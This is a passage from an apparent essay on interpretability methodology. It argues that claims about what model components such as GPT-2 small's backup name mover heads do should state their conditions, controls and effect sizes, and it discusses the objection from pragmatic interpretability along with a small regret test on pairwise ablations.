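A defensible claim about a role has to state at least the component, the behaviour, the inputs, the background, the replacement value, the score, the size of the effect with its interval, and the control. The introduction to the paper by Gong and colleagues shows what goes wrong without these details. It attributes the small loss from removing GPT-2 small's name movers to the fact that "eight documented backup name-movers compensate for their removal". This credits the whole recovery to eight heads. The paper's measurements support a more limited statement:

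In GPT-2 small, the eight backup name mover heads contribute to recovery on indirect object identification. When the outputs of the three name mover heads are set to zero and the other components still run, fixing the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model lowers the mean logit difference by a further 0.57 ± 0.09 over four samples of 96 prompts. Fixing eight random heads in the same way lowers it by 0.27 ± 0.37.

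Only the longer version shows that the two ranges overlap, which makes this comparison alone weak evidence that the backups do more of the repair than other heads would. The control also matches only the number of heads, not the damage from ablating them. A useful next experiment would use control heads whose ablation does similar damage.

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to name the alternatives they have not ruled out and to say what they varied to test the result. They recommend a weaker verb when the evidence is weak, such as "correlates with" instead of "implements". However, choosing better verbs is not enough. In their pilot study, which used language models as annotators, the share of claims judged too strongly worded ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on the model. If judgements about words such as "encodes" differ this much, researchers have to convey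 most of their meaning through the conditions and numbers they state.

### Are such claims too narrow?

A critic could object that few people need to know what eight heads do on 384 prompts. A safety team wants to know whether a model will refuse harmful requests in general, and it may not care about roles if an intervention works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a related position, pragmatic interpretability, the view that research should be judged by its success on practical tasks chosen to stand in for a larger goal.

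They reply that success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations consistent with passing the task but failing the goal. Probes can fail on new kinds of text, and edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone rephrases the question. If a claim includes its conditions, the user at least knows what to recheck before relying on it elsewhere. This reply is convincing for anyone who plans to use a result in a new setting, but less so if the setting will stay the same and the intervention has been tested there.

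A small test on Tomaszewski's network checked whether knowing about interactions is useful in practice. The program had to choose which of six pairs of components would do the least harm if switched off. Regret is 0 if it chose the best pair and 1 if it chose the worst.

| Kind of decision | Program that had learned from pairs | Adding up single removals |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy matters | 0.012 | 0.329 |
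| Ordinary pairs | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| Complementarity matters | 0.561 | 0.522 |

Knowing about interactions helped greatly with redundant pairs but hurt with ordinary ones. Over all the decisions, the two methods did not differ statistically significantly. Detailed claims about roles are therefore worth the effort mainly where components can replace one another.

Researchers can also widen a narrow claim one condition at a time, by repeating the test with other prompts, replacement values or models. Hu and colleagues add that the part of a claim that generalises may not be about individual components. In some circuits, the overall algorithm has stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the heads that carry it out have changed. A claim about copying the remaining name could therefore apply to other models, even if a claim about head 9.9 holds only for GPT-2 small.
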